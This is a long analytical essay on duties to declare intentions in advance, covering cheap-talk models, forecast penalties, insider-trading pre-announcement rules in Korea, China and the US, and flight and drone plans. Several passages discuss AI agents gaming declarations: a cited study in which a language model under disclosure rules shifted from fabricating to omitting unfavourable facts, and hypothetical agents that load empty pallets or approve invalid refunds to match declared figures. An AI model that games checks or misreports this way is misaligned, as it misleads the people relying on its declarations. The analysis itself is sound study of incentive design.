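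Now suppose a rule requires the agent to declare its need to three decimal places. If the scheduler reserved more after 0.710 than after 0.620, agents that wanted the larger reservation would all declare 0.710, whatever they needed. The scheduler would learn to treat the two figures alike, and the detailed declaration would carry no more information than the word "high". The two-message version still cuts the scheduler's average squared error by 63 percent compared with receiving no declaration.

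A duty to declare can get the truth from an agent that would otherwise stay silent, if it prefers silence to truth but truth to a lie. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant who knows which of two tasks is worth doing. She gets 3 if the employer hires her as a manager without learning which, 2 if it hires her directly for the right task, and 1 if it hires her for the wrong one. Left alone, she says nothing. If she had to name a task, she would name the right one, because she would get 2 rather than 1. The duty works as long as the agent cannot give a vague answer instead of staying silent, and *Verification Required* (2026) gives some reason to expect that it would try. When the rules of a persuasion game made a language model disclose truthfully, it largely stopped fabricating and began leaving out unfavourable facts.

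The cheap talk model assumes a single exchange in which both sides know the bias and choose their best response. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as senders and found that they revealed far more than the theory allows. The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias, so a recipient that knew the bias could subtract it to recover the true value. At a bias of 0.12, their messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as in the best equilibrium, excluding one model that often broke the required format.

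When the researchers told the models how many intervals to use, the strongest model stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages. But vagueness would not have benefited the models in this experiment, because the simulated recipient had already learned each model's usual behavior. The models may be less open where vagueness would benefit them, and we can't infer from this experiment what they would do.

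Agents that learn from their own payoffs may also keep changing what their declarations mean. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a sender that adjusts its messages by trial and error (reinforcement learning). When its interests differed from the recipient's, the meanings of its messages never settled. For lower values, it kept drifting toward whichever message had meant something slightly higher. Both sides still did better than in the best equilibrium of the original model, but Calvano and colleagues assume that the recipient always knows the sender's current habits. A scheduler that relied on last month's meanings would reserve the wrong amount.

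### Charging for inaccuracy

Charging an agent for the difference between its declaration and the outcome gives it something to lose, but an honest forecast may not be the cheapest declaration. Suppose a wind farm's output tomorrow is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. It must declare a figure today and will pay $30 for each unit of shortfall and $10 for each unit of surplus. Its average output is 50 units, but declaring 25 minimizes its expected charge.

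If the farm raises its declaration by one unit from *d*, it pays another $30 if output is below *d*, which has probability *d*/100, and saves $10 otherwise. The increase is worthwhile as long as 10 × (1 − *d*/100) is more than 30 × *d*/100, which is true when *d* is below 25. The expected charge is $375 if the farm declares 25 and $500 if it declares 50.

*Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (Wen and Pinson, 2025) gives the rule for any distribution of output. The farm should declare the level, called a quantile, that its output will fall below with a certain probability. That probability is the surplus charge divided by the sum of the two charges. Here it is 10/40, so the farm declares its 25th percentile.

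Equal charges give a probability of one half, so the farm declares its median output. The median equals the average in this example, but the two often differ. A farm that produces 20 units on nine days out of ten and 100 on the tenth has a median of 20 and an average of 28. A rule-maker that wants the average can charge for the square of the difference between declared and actual output, because the average minimises the expected squared difference.

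A declaration of 25 is still informative to a grid operator that knows the charges, but an operator that takes it literally will plan badly, since ten such farms will declare 250 units in total and produce 500 on average. Wen and Pinson assume that producers care only about average profit and are too small to move prices. They also point out that producers have to rely on forecasts because they do not know the true odds when they declare. An AI agent that badly misjudges how long its tasks take, for example, will make a misleading declaration even if it chooses the correct quantile of its forecast.

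An agent's reason to declare truthfully also depends on the form of the charge. In some power markets, every difference between declared and actual output settles at one price, which can be better or worse than the price agreed the day before. If a wind farm can sell in advance at $50 a unit but expects the later price to be $80, it does best to declare nothing and sell all its output late. *Risk Constrained Trading Strategies for Stochastic Generation with a Single-Price Balancing Market* (2017) shows that if a producer knew the direction of the price difference, its best declaration would in principle be infinite, although a bid that large would move the market. The producer would need to predict the market's imbalance but not its own output, so the grid operator would learn nothing about the wind from the declaration.

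### When the agent controls the outcome

A wind farm's output depends mostly on the weather, though the farm can reduce it. In *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme* (2025), a farm that can always cut production to the declared level, and that sees balancing prices in real time, faces no risk from a surplus. An AI agent usually has more control, because it declares its own behaviour and can change what it does to match the declaration.

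Suppose a warehouse agent declares how many pallets it will load tomorrow. Orders are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 pallets, and the agent faces the wind farm's charges of $30 for each missing pallet and $10 for each extra one. But it can also make up a shortfall with empty pallets at $5 each, which is cheaper than paying the $30 charge, so a shortfall costs it only $5 a pallet. The quantile rule then gives 10/(10 + 5), or two-thirds, and the agent declares 67 pallets instead of the 25 it would declare if it couldn't load empty ones.

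On about two days in three, orders will be below 67 and the agent will make up the difference with empty pallets. It would pass a conformance check that counts pallets every time. The haulier wanted to know how much freight to expect, but would have an exact forecast of the number of pallets and a poor one of the goods. The declaration also rose from well below average orders to well above them, although the charges stayed the same.

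Recipients sometimes want an agent to adjust its actions to fit its declaration. A drone that slows down to stay inside its declared airspace makes the declaration more useful to everyone nearby. But adjusting is a problem when the agent can satisfy the measured part of a declaration without serving the declaration's purpose. A refund agent that had declared 40 refunds and found only 31 valid claims would have a reason to approve nine invalid ones.

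### Detection and penalties

A penalty deters an agent from departing from its declaration when *pF* > *g*, where *p* is the probability of detection, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from departing. If an agent could gain $15,000 by departing and had a one in four chance of being detected, the penalty would have to exceed $60,000.

The fund's $20,000 deposit in section 1 deterred gains of up to 40 cents a share, assuming the neutral party detected every breach. If the neutral party detected only half of them, the deposit would deter gains of up to 20 cents a share.

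False alarms weaken deterrence too, because an agent that may pay the penalty anyway has less reason to comply. If the checker wrongly penalises a compliant agent with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > *g*. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the $60,000 penalty in the first example would have to rise to $75,000. A wider tolerance reduces false alarms but also lets real departures through.

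The condition applies to departures that someone can detect. If an agent lies about its motive, or declares something so vague that almost any action would fit, *p* is close to zero and no realistic penalty will be large enough. The principal's assets also limit *F*, since a company with only $10,000 could not pay a larger fine.

The condition also assumes that whoever decides to depart from the plan weighs the penalty against the gain. With an AI agent, the software acts but the principal pays the fine, so the fine affects the agent only if the principal responds by changing the agent's instructions, training or access. If the agent departs from its declaration by mistake, a larger fine gives the principal a reason to buy better controls but does not change the agent's calculation when it acts.

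### The right to withdraw

An agent that can freely withdraw its declaration holds an option, which is a right to do something without an obligation to do it. Suppose an agent declares that it will sell 50,000 shares in a month at the market price. By then it will have learned whether the shares are worth $8 more or $8 less than that price, and the two are equally likely. If it must sell either way, it gains $8 a share half the time and loses $8 the other half, so its average gain is zero. If it may withdraw, it sells only when the shares are worth less than the price, so its average gain is $4 a share, or $200,000 in total.

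That $200,000 is the option value, and it gives the agent a reason to declare a sale every month even if it has no particular wish to sell. Half of these declarations lead to nothing. Worse, the sales that do go ahead are the ones in which the buyer overpays. This can happen even if every declaration is true when the agent files it.

The right to withdraw is worth more when the agent might learn more before acting. If the shares could be worth $16 more or less than the price, the right would be worth twice as much. A longer lead time usually increases its value, because more news arrives between the declaration and the action. A rule-maker that lengthens the lead time to help recipients therefore also gives the agent more temptation to drop the plan, a problem that insider trading regulators have had to confront.

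A withdrawal fee reduces the option value, but a small one leaves much of it. With a fee of $5 a share, the agent still withdraws whenever the shares are worth keeping, because selling them would cost it $8 a share. Its average gain falls from $4 to $1.50 a share, so filing is still profitable. The gain disappears only when the fee reaches $8.

The calculation assumes that the agent withdraws for profit. A language-model agent might also drop a plan because a tool returned an unexpected result, or because it discovered that the action would harm someone, in which case most principals would want it to stop. A fee high enough to deter profitable withdrawals would also penalise these withdrawals. Exempting them would protect an agent that stops for a good reason, but a dishonest principal could then falsely cite such a reason to avoid the fee.

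## What happened when company insiders had to announce their trades?

Insiders at listed companies are a hard test of a duty to declare, because they can profit from what other investors don't know. South Korea and China require insiders to announce sales in advance, while the United States relies on non-binding notices and on trading plans that insiders adopt privately. Insiders have found ways around these rules, but a longer waiting period in the United States stopped one common abuse.

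### Why an announcement makes insiders trade less

Suppose a director owns shares priced at $100 and knows that the company's next results will cut the price to $80. If she sells in secret, she gets close to $100 a share. If she has to announce the sale a month ahead, investors will wonder why she is selling, and the price may fall before she can sell. It might fall to $97 if they assume she has a tax bill, or to $85 if they guess the truth. She has to decide how many shares to sell before she knows what price she will get.

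Lenkey's *Advance disclosure of insider trading* (2014) models an insider who must announce her trades in advance. Because she doesn't know what price she will get, she trades less on what she knows. Other investors then lose less to someone better informed (adverse selection) and can share risk with her on better terms. This helps her too, since insiders often have too much of their wealth in one company. Welfare therefore tends to rise on both sides, but prices become less informative because her trades reflect less of what she knows. *Revisiting advance disclosure of insider trading* (2019) corrected the mathematics, showing that the model has an equilibrium only under a certain restriction on its parameters, and that this equilibrium is unique.

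Deng, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Disclosing and Cooling-Off*, reached the opposite conclusion about prices. Lenkey's outside investors have no information of their own, but Deng and colleagues include speculators who do. The dealer who sets the price sees only the total of everyone's orders unless the insider announces his trade. The announced order reveals part of what the insider knows, and the dealer can subtract it from the total to learn more from the remaining orders.

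More accurate prices can still leave people worse off, because investors cannot share the risk of a price fall once the price has fallen. In this model, if the insider's ordinary reasons for selling are strong enough, announcing the sale harms every investor, including the insider. Outside investors tend to gain when the insider knows a lot and has little other reason to sell. A rule-maker would therefore want to require announcements only from the informed insiders, but usually can't tell who they are.

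### South Korea's fine

The Korean rule exempts insiders only if their trades come to both less than 1 percent of the company's shares and less than 5 billion won. At a company worth 100 billion won, a sale of 2 billion won needs a notice because it is 2 percent of the shares. The thresholds include trades from the previous six months, according to a summary by the law firm Kim & Chang for Legal 500, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting up a sale. An insider also cannot file a second plan before finishing the first, so nobody can file several and carry out only the best one.

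The fine is much weaker. Suppose a shareholder wants to sell 100 billion won of shares and expects the announcement to lower the price by 5 percent. Selling without notice would save 5 billion won, but the largest possible fine is 2 billion. If the company is worth 1 trillion won, the fine cannot exceed 200 million, one twenty-fifth of the saving.

The maximum fine is 0.02 percent of the company's value, so for someone selling a fraction *s* of the shares, it is at most 0.0002/*s* of the sale. That is 2 percent of the proceeds for a 1 percent stake, but only 0.2 percent for a 10 percent stake. The sales most likely to move the price therefore carry the smallest fines relative to their proceeds. Violations are likely to be detected because Korean insiders already had to disclose their trades afterwards, as the Financial Services Commission noted in its 2022 outline. In the deterrence condition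 in section 3, the chance of detection *p* is therefore high, but the fine *F* is too small.

The fine can also be as low as 0.004 percent of the company's value, a fifth of the maximum, according to Shin & Kim (2024), another law firm. The Financial Services Commission's *Capital Market Rule Changes Proposed to Strengthen Response against Unfair Trading Activities* (July 2025) proposed doubling the minimum for disclosure violations to two-fifths of the maximum. The maximum would stay the same, so the shareholder in the example would still be better off paying it.

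Korean law has a heavier penalty for trading on undisclosed information. At the time of the proposal, it was a surcharge of 50 to 200 percent of the profit, and the commission proposed raising the minimum to 100 percent, which would take away the whole gain. But the regulator must show that the insider used such information, whereas the duty to give notice applies whatever the insider knows. A founder with no inside information who skipped the notice to avoid the price fall it would cause would probably face only the smaller fine. The 2022 outline also mentioned criminal penalties, but Kim & Chang list only an administrative fine for breaching the final rule.

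Many shareholders sold before the rule took effect, apparently because they expected giving notice to cost them money. In *Block deals of Korean stocks surge ahead of tighter regulation*, Bae (2024) reports that block deals, which are large sales arranged outside normal trading, reached 4.82 trillion won between 2 January and 16 May 2024, up from 687 billion won in the first five months of 2023. ION Analytics' *South Korean block deals hit record high in 1Q* (2024) reports that block deals in the first quarter of 2024 were eight times those of the previous quarter.

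The Samsung family accounted for about 65.2 percent of the 2024 total. It had been paying a 12 trillion won inheritance tax bill in instalments since 2021, so it would have needed to sell shares at some point anyway. Without the family, the 2024 total was about 1.7 trillion won, still more than double the 2023 total. Parliament passed the rule in December 2023 and it took effect the following July, which gave other insiders seven months to sell without announcing it first.

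Some large shareholders have since complied at considerable cost. On 24 April 2026, the semiconductor supplier Leeno Industrial announced that its chief executive would sell 7 million shares, 9.18 percent of the company, between 26 May and 24 June. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Leeno Industrial Plunges 11% After Hours*, the filing gave an expected price of 123,300 won a share, or 863.1 billion won in total. The stated purpose, "asset management through the sale of held shares", could describe almost any sale. The shares fell 11 percent that evening. *Catalyst Event* (2026), a record of market events by the index firm Akros, puts the fall on the next trading day at 14 percent.

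According to Akros, the chief executive sold all 7 million shares on 12 June for about 731.5 billion won. That is 104,500 won a share, 15 percent below the expected price. The shortfall was about 132 billion won, roughly 70 times the largest fine for skipping the notice. The announcement may not have caused the whole shortfall, since buyers of a large block usually want a discount and a share price can move a lot in seven weeks for other reasons.

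The chief executive did keep to the plan, however, and the proceeds were within the 30 percent tolerance. The excuse for market swings applies only if the price moved at least 30 percent from its close on the day before the filing, twice the shortfall in this sale. The fine cannot explain why the chief executive accepted such a loss. Reputation may have mattered more to the chief executive, who still owned a quarter of the company after the sale and so had reason to care what other investors thought of it.

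One sale cannot show whether Korean insiders now avoid fewer losses. Researchers would need to compare share prices after many insider sales, as they have done for China and the United States.

### Accurate announcements before bad news in China

Since 2017, China has required company insiders to sell shares according to plans announced in advance. An insider must state the amount, the reason and the selling period, then wait 15 days before selling (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025, *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*). *Sell-by-plan mandate and opportunistic insider selling* (Ye, Zeng and Zhang, 2025) found that the requirement can reduce opportunistic selling, but that insiders widely got around it by starting their plans before bad news.

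Suppose a director learns on 1 March that the quarterly results, due on 30 April, will be poor. She announces a sale that day, starts selling on 16 March and finishes weeks before the results come out. She sells the amount she announced on the dates she announced, so she would pass any conformance check. Only her stated reason might be false, and nobody can easily check that. A 30-day wait like Korea's would still let her start selling on 31 March. A 90-day wait would prevent her from trading ahead of the news, because she could not sell until 30 May, a month after the results came out.

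Ye and colleagues found that when an insider announced a plan, investors in the Chinese market could not tell whether the motive was opportunistic, so they could not protect themselves by reading the announcements carefully.

Announcing sales in advance is costly for insiders with ordinary reasons to sell. Suppose one in four announced sales precedes news that will cut the price by 20 percent, and the other three don't precede any news. Investors who know this ratio but can't tell the sales apart should lower the price by 5 percent after every announcement. The three ordinary sellers each lose 5 percent, while the informed seller loses 5 percent instead of 20. If one ordinary seller decides to keep her shares because of this loss, one in three of the remaining sales precedes bad news, and the price drop after each announcement grows to 6.7 percent.

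In Deng and colleagues' model, an insider who must disclose a trade expects no profit from inside knowledge, because the price already allows for it. The same is true on average in the example, where the three ordinary sellers together lose exactly what the informed seller saves. But the informed seller still has a good reason to file.

Ye and colleagues found most of the gaming in companies with weak governance and very little in companies with strong governance. This is probably because a board, unlike investors who read the announcement, knows what the April results will look like and can refuse to let a director start a plan in March.

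### Two kinds of advance statement in the United States

In the US, insiders use one form to warn investors that they may sell, and can use a separate arrangement to fix the decision before they learn more. The Korean rule combines these two functions.

Insiders announce planned sales on Form 144, which covers certain shares that the company has not registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The form lists the seller, the number of shares and the approximate sale date, but it does not oblige the insider to sell. An insider who does not sell on the stated date can complete the sale within 90 days without filing again, or keep the shares with almost no penalty.

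Insiders often hold back shares they had announced they would sell. *How Insiders' Decision to Retain Shares Offers Valuable Information*, Voelcker's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a study of more than 100,000 notices from 2008 to 2019. Insiders held back some or all of the shares on the target date in 36.2 percent of proposed sales. They completed many of these sales later in the 90-day period, but never completed 16.2 percent of all proposed sales.

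Insiders who announced a sale and then kept their shares tended to be right. Over the following month, shares in their companies returned about 0.33 percentage points more than shares in companies where insiders completed their sales. That is $3,300 on $1 million of stock, so the average gain from dropping a sale is modest. The difference came mainly from senior insiders, such as chief executives and board members, and decisions by lower-ranking insiders did not predict returns. When insiders broke a routine selling schedule to keep their shares, the difference rose to 0.50 points. This looks like the option value described in section 3, although many of the dropped sales must have had ordinary causes.

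Other investors can't be certain that an insider has dropped an announced sale until the 90-day period ends, even if the insider decided on the third day to keep the shares. Voelcker also found that a missing notice from an insider who would normally have filed one predicts higher returns, so attentive investors could learn something from insiders who file nothing.

The second arrangement is a trading plan under SEC Rule 10b5-1. An insider who has no important undisclosed information fixes her future sales in a plan. If she later learns bad news and the sales go ahead, she can use the plan as a defence against a charge of insider trading. The plan commits her in advance but doesn't necessarily notify the public. Even now, the company only has to disclose it in its next quarterly or annual report. Deng and colleagues model an insider whose plan becomes public as soon as she adopts it, so their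 results fit Korea and China better than the United States.

### The 90-day wait

Before 2023, US insiders could adopt a trading plan and start selling the same day, run several plans at once, and cancel any they no longer wanted. An amendment that the SEC adopted in December 2022 restricted overlapping plans and required directors and officers to certify, when adopting a plan, that they had no inside information. They also had to wait at least 90 days before the first sale, and until two business days after the company had reported its results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan. The second condition ties the wait to the release of those results, unlike a fixed period such as China's.

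Kim and colleagues examined 174,634 sales by directors and officers between 2021 and 2024. Among sales under plans with a known adoption date, the share made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1 percent to 1.7 percent. Most of the early sales moved to between 90 and 120 days after adoption, so insiders were waiting about as long as they had to. An insider who sells too soon isn't fined, but loses the legal defence that was the reason for adopting a plan.

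The sales also became less profitable. Before the amendment, share prices tended to rise until an insider sold under a plan and fall afterwards, most clearly when the sale came within 90 days of adopting the plan. After the amendment, prices rose slightly once the insider had sold. Returns relative to the market were 1.9 percentage points higher than before the amendment in the 30 days after a plan sale, and 6.3 points higher over 180 days. Insiders became 3.4 percentage points less likely to sell under a plan before disappointing earnings.

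A rise in the share price before a sale and a fall after it do not prove that the insider knew anything. Sen (2008), in *Are Pre-planned Insider Sales Strategically Timed?*, pointed out that many plans contain limit orders, which sell only if the price reaches a set level. If the price is $100 and the plan is to sell at $110, the sale can only happen after a rise. Sen showed that limit orders bias the usual estimates of how the price moves after the sale, and found no significant difference between plan sales and other insider sales. This objection is weaker when plan sales before the amendment are compared with those after it, unless insiders also changed how they used limit orders.

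Two other events make the comparison harder to interpret. Share prices fell sharply in 2022, before the amendment took effect, and rose strongly afterwards. On 1 March 2023, US authorities announced their first criminal prosecution for insider trading under a 10b5-1 plan, which may have frightened insiders as much as the new rule did. Kim and colleagues used insider sales outside plans as a comparison group, since both events should have affected those too, and found that plan sales improved more. When they left out the 2022 bear market, this difference remained, but the fall in plan sales before bad earnings, which they measured without the comparison group, disappeared.

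The share of insider sales made under plans fell only slightly after the amendment, from 52.5 to 50.3 percent, although critics had predicted that insiders would stop using plans, which are voluntary. The share fell more among insiders who had previously sold within 90 days of adopting a plan. They made far fewer plan sales but about the same number of other sales, so the rule seems to have reduced their selling and not just moved it outside plans. However, their sales outside plans, which the waiting period does not cover, still tended to come before price falls.

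The amendment may also have made prices less efficient, as Lenkey's model would predict. Kim and colleagues compared price swings over shorter and longer intervals. If prices absorb information quickly, the two should match once adjusted for length. The gap between them widened at the companies where early sales had been most common. But the intervals ranged from five seconds to half an hour, so the result is only weak evidence about how well prices reflect a company's long-term prospects.

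A waiting period also does little to stop an insider who can influence the news. In *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?*, Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) studied chief executives' sales before the amendment and found opportunism both inside and outside plans, though less inside. Chief executives could get around the rule by using their control over financial reporting and business decisions. For example, one with a sale scheduled for June could delay spending to improve the results published in May. Like the warehouse agent in section 3 that loaded empty pallets, such an executive keeps to the declared plan but changes the circumstances around it.

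### Plans that insiders drop

The 90-day wait stops an insider from selling on fresh bad news, but she can still cancel a planned sale on fresh good news. US insider trading law applies to purchases and sales, and cancelling a sale is neither. A longer wait gives her more time to hear good news before the sale.

Kim and colleagues found 311 discretionary cancellations of sales plans in company reports from June 2023 to June 2025. They excluded cases where the insider had left the company, the plan had finished or a new plan had replaced it. On average, insiders cancelled 213 days after adopting the plan and 246 days before it was due to end. Share prices had been rising before the cancellations and kept rising afterwards.

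When the SEC consulted on the amendment, the law firm Wilson Sonsini argued that some insiders cancel a sale at a very favourable price because they don't want to appear to profit from inside knowledge. That would explain why cancellations follow price rises, but not why prices went on rising afterwards. Fich and colleagues also found that chief executives appeared to benefit from inside information by cancelling plans selectively.

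Cancellations were rare compared with the number of sales. The duty to report them may have deterred some insiders, but nobody can know without comparable records from before the amendment. The count also misses some abandoned sales. For example, an insider whose plan allows sales only above $110 can keep her shares without cancelling anything if the price stays at $100.

The public heard about the cancellations 82 days later on average, because companies only had to disclose them in the next quarterly or annual report. Kim and colleagues interpret this delay as a compromise. Several commenters had told the SEC that immediate disclosure could, for example, tip off sophisticated investors to a coming merger. Reporting a cancellation can therefore reveal something the company has a legitimate reason to keep secret.

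Faster reporting did work for a different abuse. Insiders who give shares to charity get a larger tax deduction if the price is high on the date of the gift, and some appear to have backdated their gifts to take advantage of this. The amendment shortened the deadline for reporting gifts, and the average delay fell from 54.8 days to five. For gifts above $1 million, prices no longer fell after the reported date. But a short deadline prevents backdating directly, because it leaves the insider only a few past dates to choose from. If an insider had to report a cancellation within two days, other investors would learn of her decision sooner, but she could still keep her shares and profit from the good news.

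A stricter approach is to forbid cancellation. In the model in Lenkey's *Cancellable Insider Trading Plans* (2019), 10b5-1 plans generally raise welfare even when insiders can cancel them, as long as insiders know sufficiently more than other investors. Removing the right to cancel raises welfare further in a large share of the cases the model covers. Voelcker objects that regulators cannot force insiders to complete their sales, because personal circumstances change.

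Korea comes closer to forbidding cancellation than the United States does, but insiders can quickly qualify for its exception for price swings. According to Akros, the chief executive of the drug company Samchundang Pharm announced on 24 March 2026 that he would sell 265,700 shares, 1.13 percent of the company, to pay gift tax. A week later, the shares fell by the Korean exchanges' daily limit of 30 percent, according to Financial News' *Did they openly manipulate the stock price?* (2026). The company was denying allegations of stock manipulation at the time, so the planned sale was not the only pressure on the price.

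On 6 April, the chief executive dropped the plan, then worth 250 billion won, according to Digital Today's *Samchundang Pharm scraps 250 billion won block deal*. The rule allowed withdrawal without a fine if the shares had fallen at least 30 percent from their close on the day before the filing. Otherwise, the maximum fine was 2 billion won, or 0.8 percent of the planned sale.

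## Why do flight plans work, and when have airlines gamed them?

A pilot benefits when air traffic controllers believe a flight plan, because they use it to keep other aircraft away, whereas a company insider usually does worse when investors believe an announced sale. Yet US airlines once hid delays and cancellations from the authorities, because an airline that reported them could lose its place in the queue to land. Drone operators now have their own system of declarations, which gives them reasons to file too early and to reserve more airspace than they need.

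### What a flight plan does

A flight plan identifies the aircraft and lists the departure point, destination, route, flying time, number of people on board and pilot's contact details. AOPA, an association of US pilots, says pilots must file one under instrument flight rules, which they follow in cloud and poor visibility. Filing is optional under visual flight rules, where pilots look out for other aircraft themselves.

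An instrument flight plan is a request for approval. In bad weather, a pilot must file a complete plan and receive a clearance before entering controlled airspace, according to *Section 1. Preflight* of the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots. The agency advises filing at least 30 minutes before departure. If the clearance differs from the plan in route or altitude, the pilot must follow the clearance. According to AOPA, the regional control centre sends the plan to the other facilities along the route, and any later change of route comes from a controller.

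Pilots don't have to report small differences from the plan. A pilot should tell controllers if the aircraft's average cruising speed differs from the filed speed by 5 percent or 10 knots, whichever is greater. For larger changes in flight, the pilot asks for a new clearance. US rules let a pilot deviate from a clearance without asking only in an emergency or in response to an onboard collision warning, and the pilot must then notify controllers as soon as possible. Controllers can check the pilot's account against radar, which makes it harder to invent an excuse, a problem raised in section 3.

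Unused plans also need to lapse, or controllers would keep allowing for flights that never take place. Most US control centres delete a plan if the aircraft hasn't left within a set time, at least two hours after its proposed departure. At an airport without a working control tower, a clearance can also have a "void time", after which the pilot may no longer take off on it. According to the FAA's *AIM* (2021), other instrument traffic at the airport stops until the pilot makes contact or until 30 minutes after the void time. A pilot who decides not to leave and tells nobody can therefore delay other instrument flights, and may also start a search for a missing aircraft.

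### Why pilots mostly tell the truth

Suppose a pilot files for 8,000 feet but intends to fly at 10,000. A controller who believes the plan may clear another aircraft through 10,000 feet at the same place, and the pilot could die in the collision. The pilot gains nothing from the lie that would justify this risk. Radar would also show within minutes that the aircraft wasn't at the altitude filed, so the controller doesn't have to rely on the pilot's honesty. The declaration is both self-committing and self-signalling in the sense of section 3.

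Pilots have a reason to file a flight plan even when nobody requires it. If a pilot flying under visual rules does not close the plan within half an hour of the expected arrival, search and rescue begins. The FAA calls filing "an excellent low cost insurance policy". Pilots also have a reason to file accurately, because a false destination would send searchers to the wrong place. They sometimes forget to close their plans, which wastes the searchers' time, but they gain nothing by forgetting.

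Aircraft entering an air defence identification zone, a belt of airspace that a country monitors for security, must generally file a flight plan even when flying under visual rules. A smuggler would want the authorities to believe a false plan, so the authorities can't count on self-interest to make these declarations truthful. They depend much more on radar and on being able to intercept the aircraft.

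### The queue to land

When fog or storms reduce the number of aircraft that can land at an airport, the FAA may run a ground delay program, which holds flights at their departure airports and gives each one a later arrival time, or slot. This avoids long waits in the air and diversions to other airports, according to *Ground Delay Program* by NBAA, which represents companies that use aircraft for business.

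A late arrival slot costs an airline money, so airlines compete for the early ones. The FAA used to allocate slots by each flight's estimated time of arrival. Evans, Egorov and Munn write in *Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM* that this led airlines to stop disclosing delays and cancellations.

Suppose fog closes an airport until 10:00, after which one aircraft can land every 20 minutes. Three flights, each from a different airline, are due at 9:50, 9:55 and 10:00, and none has taken off yet. The second has a fault that will take 15 minutes to fix, so it can't arrive before 10:10.

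| Flight | Scheduled arrival | Slot under the old rule if the airline hides the fault | Slot under the old rule if it reports the fault | Slot under the new rule if it reports the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9:50 | 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Second, with the fault | 9:55 | 10:20 | 10:40 | 10:20 |
| Third | 10:00 | 10:40 | 10:20 | 10:40 |

Under the old rule, reporting the fault changes the second flight's estimated arrival to 10:10, which puts it behind the third flight and delays it by 20 minutes. If the airline doesn't report the fault, the flight gets the 10:20 slot and mechanics finish the repair while it waits. The rule would therefore penalize the airline for reporting a fault that caused no delay itself.

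In the late 1990s the FAA began allocating slots by the original schedule, a method called ration-by-schedule. The second flight now keeps its 10:20 slot whatever the airline reports. An airline could still try to claim an early slot by scheduling a flight it doesn't expect to operate, but it would have to do so before anyone knew about the fog and sell tickets for a flight it meant to cancel.

Ration-by-schedule removes the penalty for reporting but gives an airline little reason to report. A second step, called compression, provides one. Suppose the fault is worse and the second flight, which holds the 10:20 slot, can't arrive before 10:30. If the airline reports this, compression moves the third flight up to 10:20 and gives the second flight the 10:40 slot. If the airline doesn't report it, the 10:20 slot goes unused, the third flight lands at 10:40, and the second has to wait until 11:00.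 Reporting therefore saves both flights 20 minutes.

Compression also rewards an airline for reporting a cancellation. Suppose the airline cancels the second flight but has another, scheduled for 10:30, with a slot at 11:00. That flight can't arrive early enough to use the 10:20 slot, so compression gives 10:20 to the third flight and moves the airline's later flight up to 10:40. According to Evans and colleagues, the procedure compensates the airline as far as possible for the slot it gives up.

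The reform was part of a wider program called Collaborative Decision Making. Fearing and Barnhart describe it as highly successful in practice, with the FAA acting as a mediator and leaving as many decisions as possible to the airlines. Their verdict covers the whole program, which also gave airlines more freedom to rearrange their own flights, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from better reporting. The change in incentives is easier to establish because it follows from the allocation rule.

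The FAA stopped using airlines' latest reports to decide how good a slot they deserved and used the reports only to fill gaps, so it didn't have to catch or punish airlines that kept quiet. Under Sato's sample rules in section 2, by contrast, an agent that honestly declares low confidence loses its permission, much as an airline that honestly reported a delay used to lose its slot.

### How a drone declares its flight

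Most small drones fly too low and in too many places for human controllers to direct each one. Instead, their operators can share flight plans through software services that check the plans against one another. *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), an industry standard from the standards body ASTM International, sets out how the services should do this. Section 1 discusses Xue and colleagues' study of this standard.

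Suppose a delivery drone is going to fly 6 kilometres across a town. The operator's service covers the route with a series of timed blocks of airspace. The size of the blocks depends on how accurately the drone can navigate and hold its course, with some allowance for wind and a late start. The service looks up which other services have flights nearby, gets the details from them and checks for conflicts. Two flights conflict if a block from one and a block from the other overlap in time and share even one point in space.

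If there is no forbidden conflict, the plan becomes "accepted" and the other services can see it. If there is one, the result depends on the national regulator's priorities. For example, a parcel delivery might have to make way for an ambulance drone. When two flights have equal priority and the regulator doesn't allow them to overlap, the one planned first keeps its airspace and the other has to change its route or time.

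The operator activates the plan when it is ready to fly, and a monitoring service then compares the drone's position with the declared airspace. If the drone leaves that airspace, its plan becomes "nonconforming", and services with flights nearby receive a warning and can ask for the drone's position. The plan can return to normal if the drone gets back inside an approved plan. If the drone stays outside for too long, the plan becomes "contingent" and remains so until the operation ends. A plan also becomes nonconforming if the operator tries to start early or late, which discourages operators from treating the declared times as approximate.

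The drone or its operator usually supplies the position data, whereas radar gives a controller an independent view of an aircraft. The standard treats a drone as nonconforming if its position reports stop for too long, so an operator can't hide a departure from the flight plan by switching the reports off. The operator could still send false positions, but that would endanger its own drone. The standard also lets operators use their own methods of detecting departures from the plan if the regulator approves them, for example when a drone is inside a tunnel and can't transmit.

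Another service notifies operators whose drones stray too often. This is useful if the cause is a badly drawn plan or an optimistic estimate of how well the drone flies. If the operator was saving money by declaring smaller blocks than its drones could keep to, a notice would be a weak deterrent unless a regulator acted on it.

ASTM's safety analysis estimates that checking plans before take-off makes collisions between participating drones roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The figure depends on how many operators take part and how often their drones stray from their plans, and it doesn't cover crewed aircraft outside the system. In Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, Reinaldo Negron of the drone delivery company Wing says that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory validated the safety case, and that US operations using ASTM's standard have made "tremendous progress".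 Wing would benefit from rules that accept the standard, but the laboratory's validation is independent of the company.

Some flights can't be planned in detail. Commercial UAV News reported the concern that emergency responders often can't say exactly where a drone will be at a given time. The ASTM standard lets them reserve one large area for the whole flight without stating a path. That declaration is honest, but it keeps everyone else out of more airspace than a detailed plan would.

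### Rules in the United States and Europe

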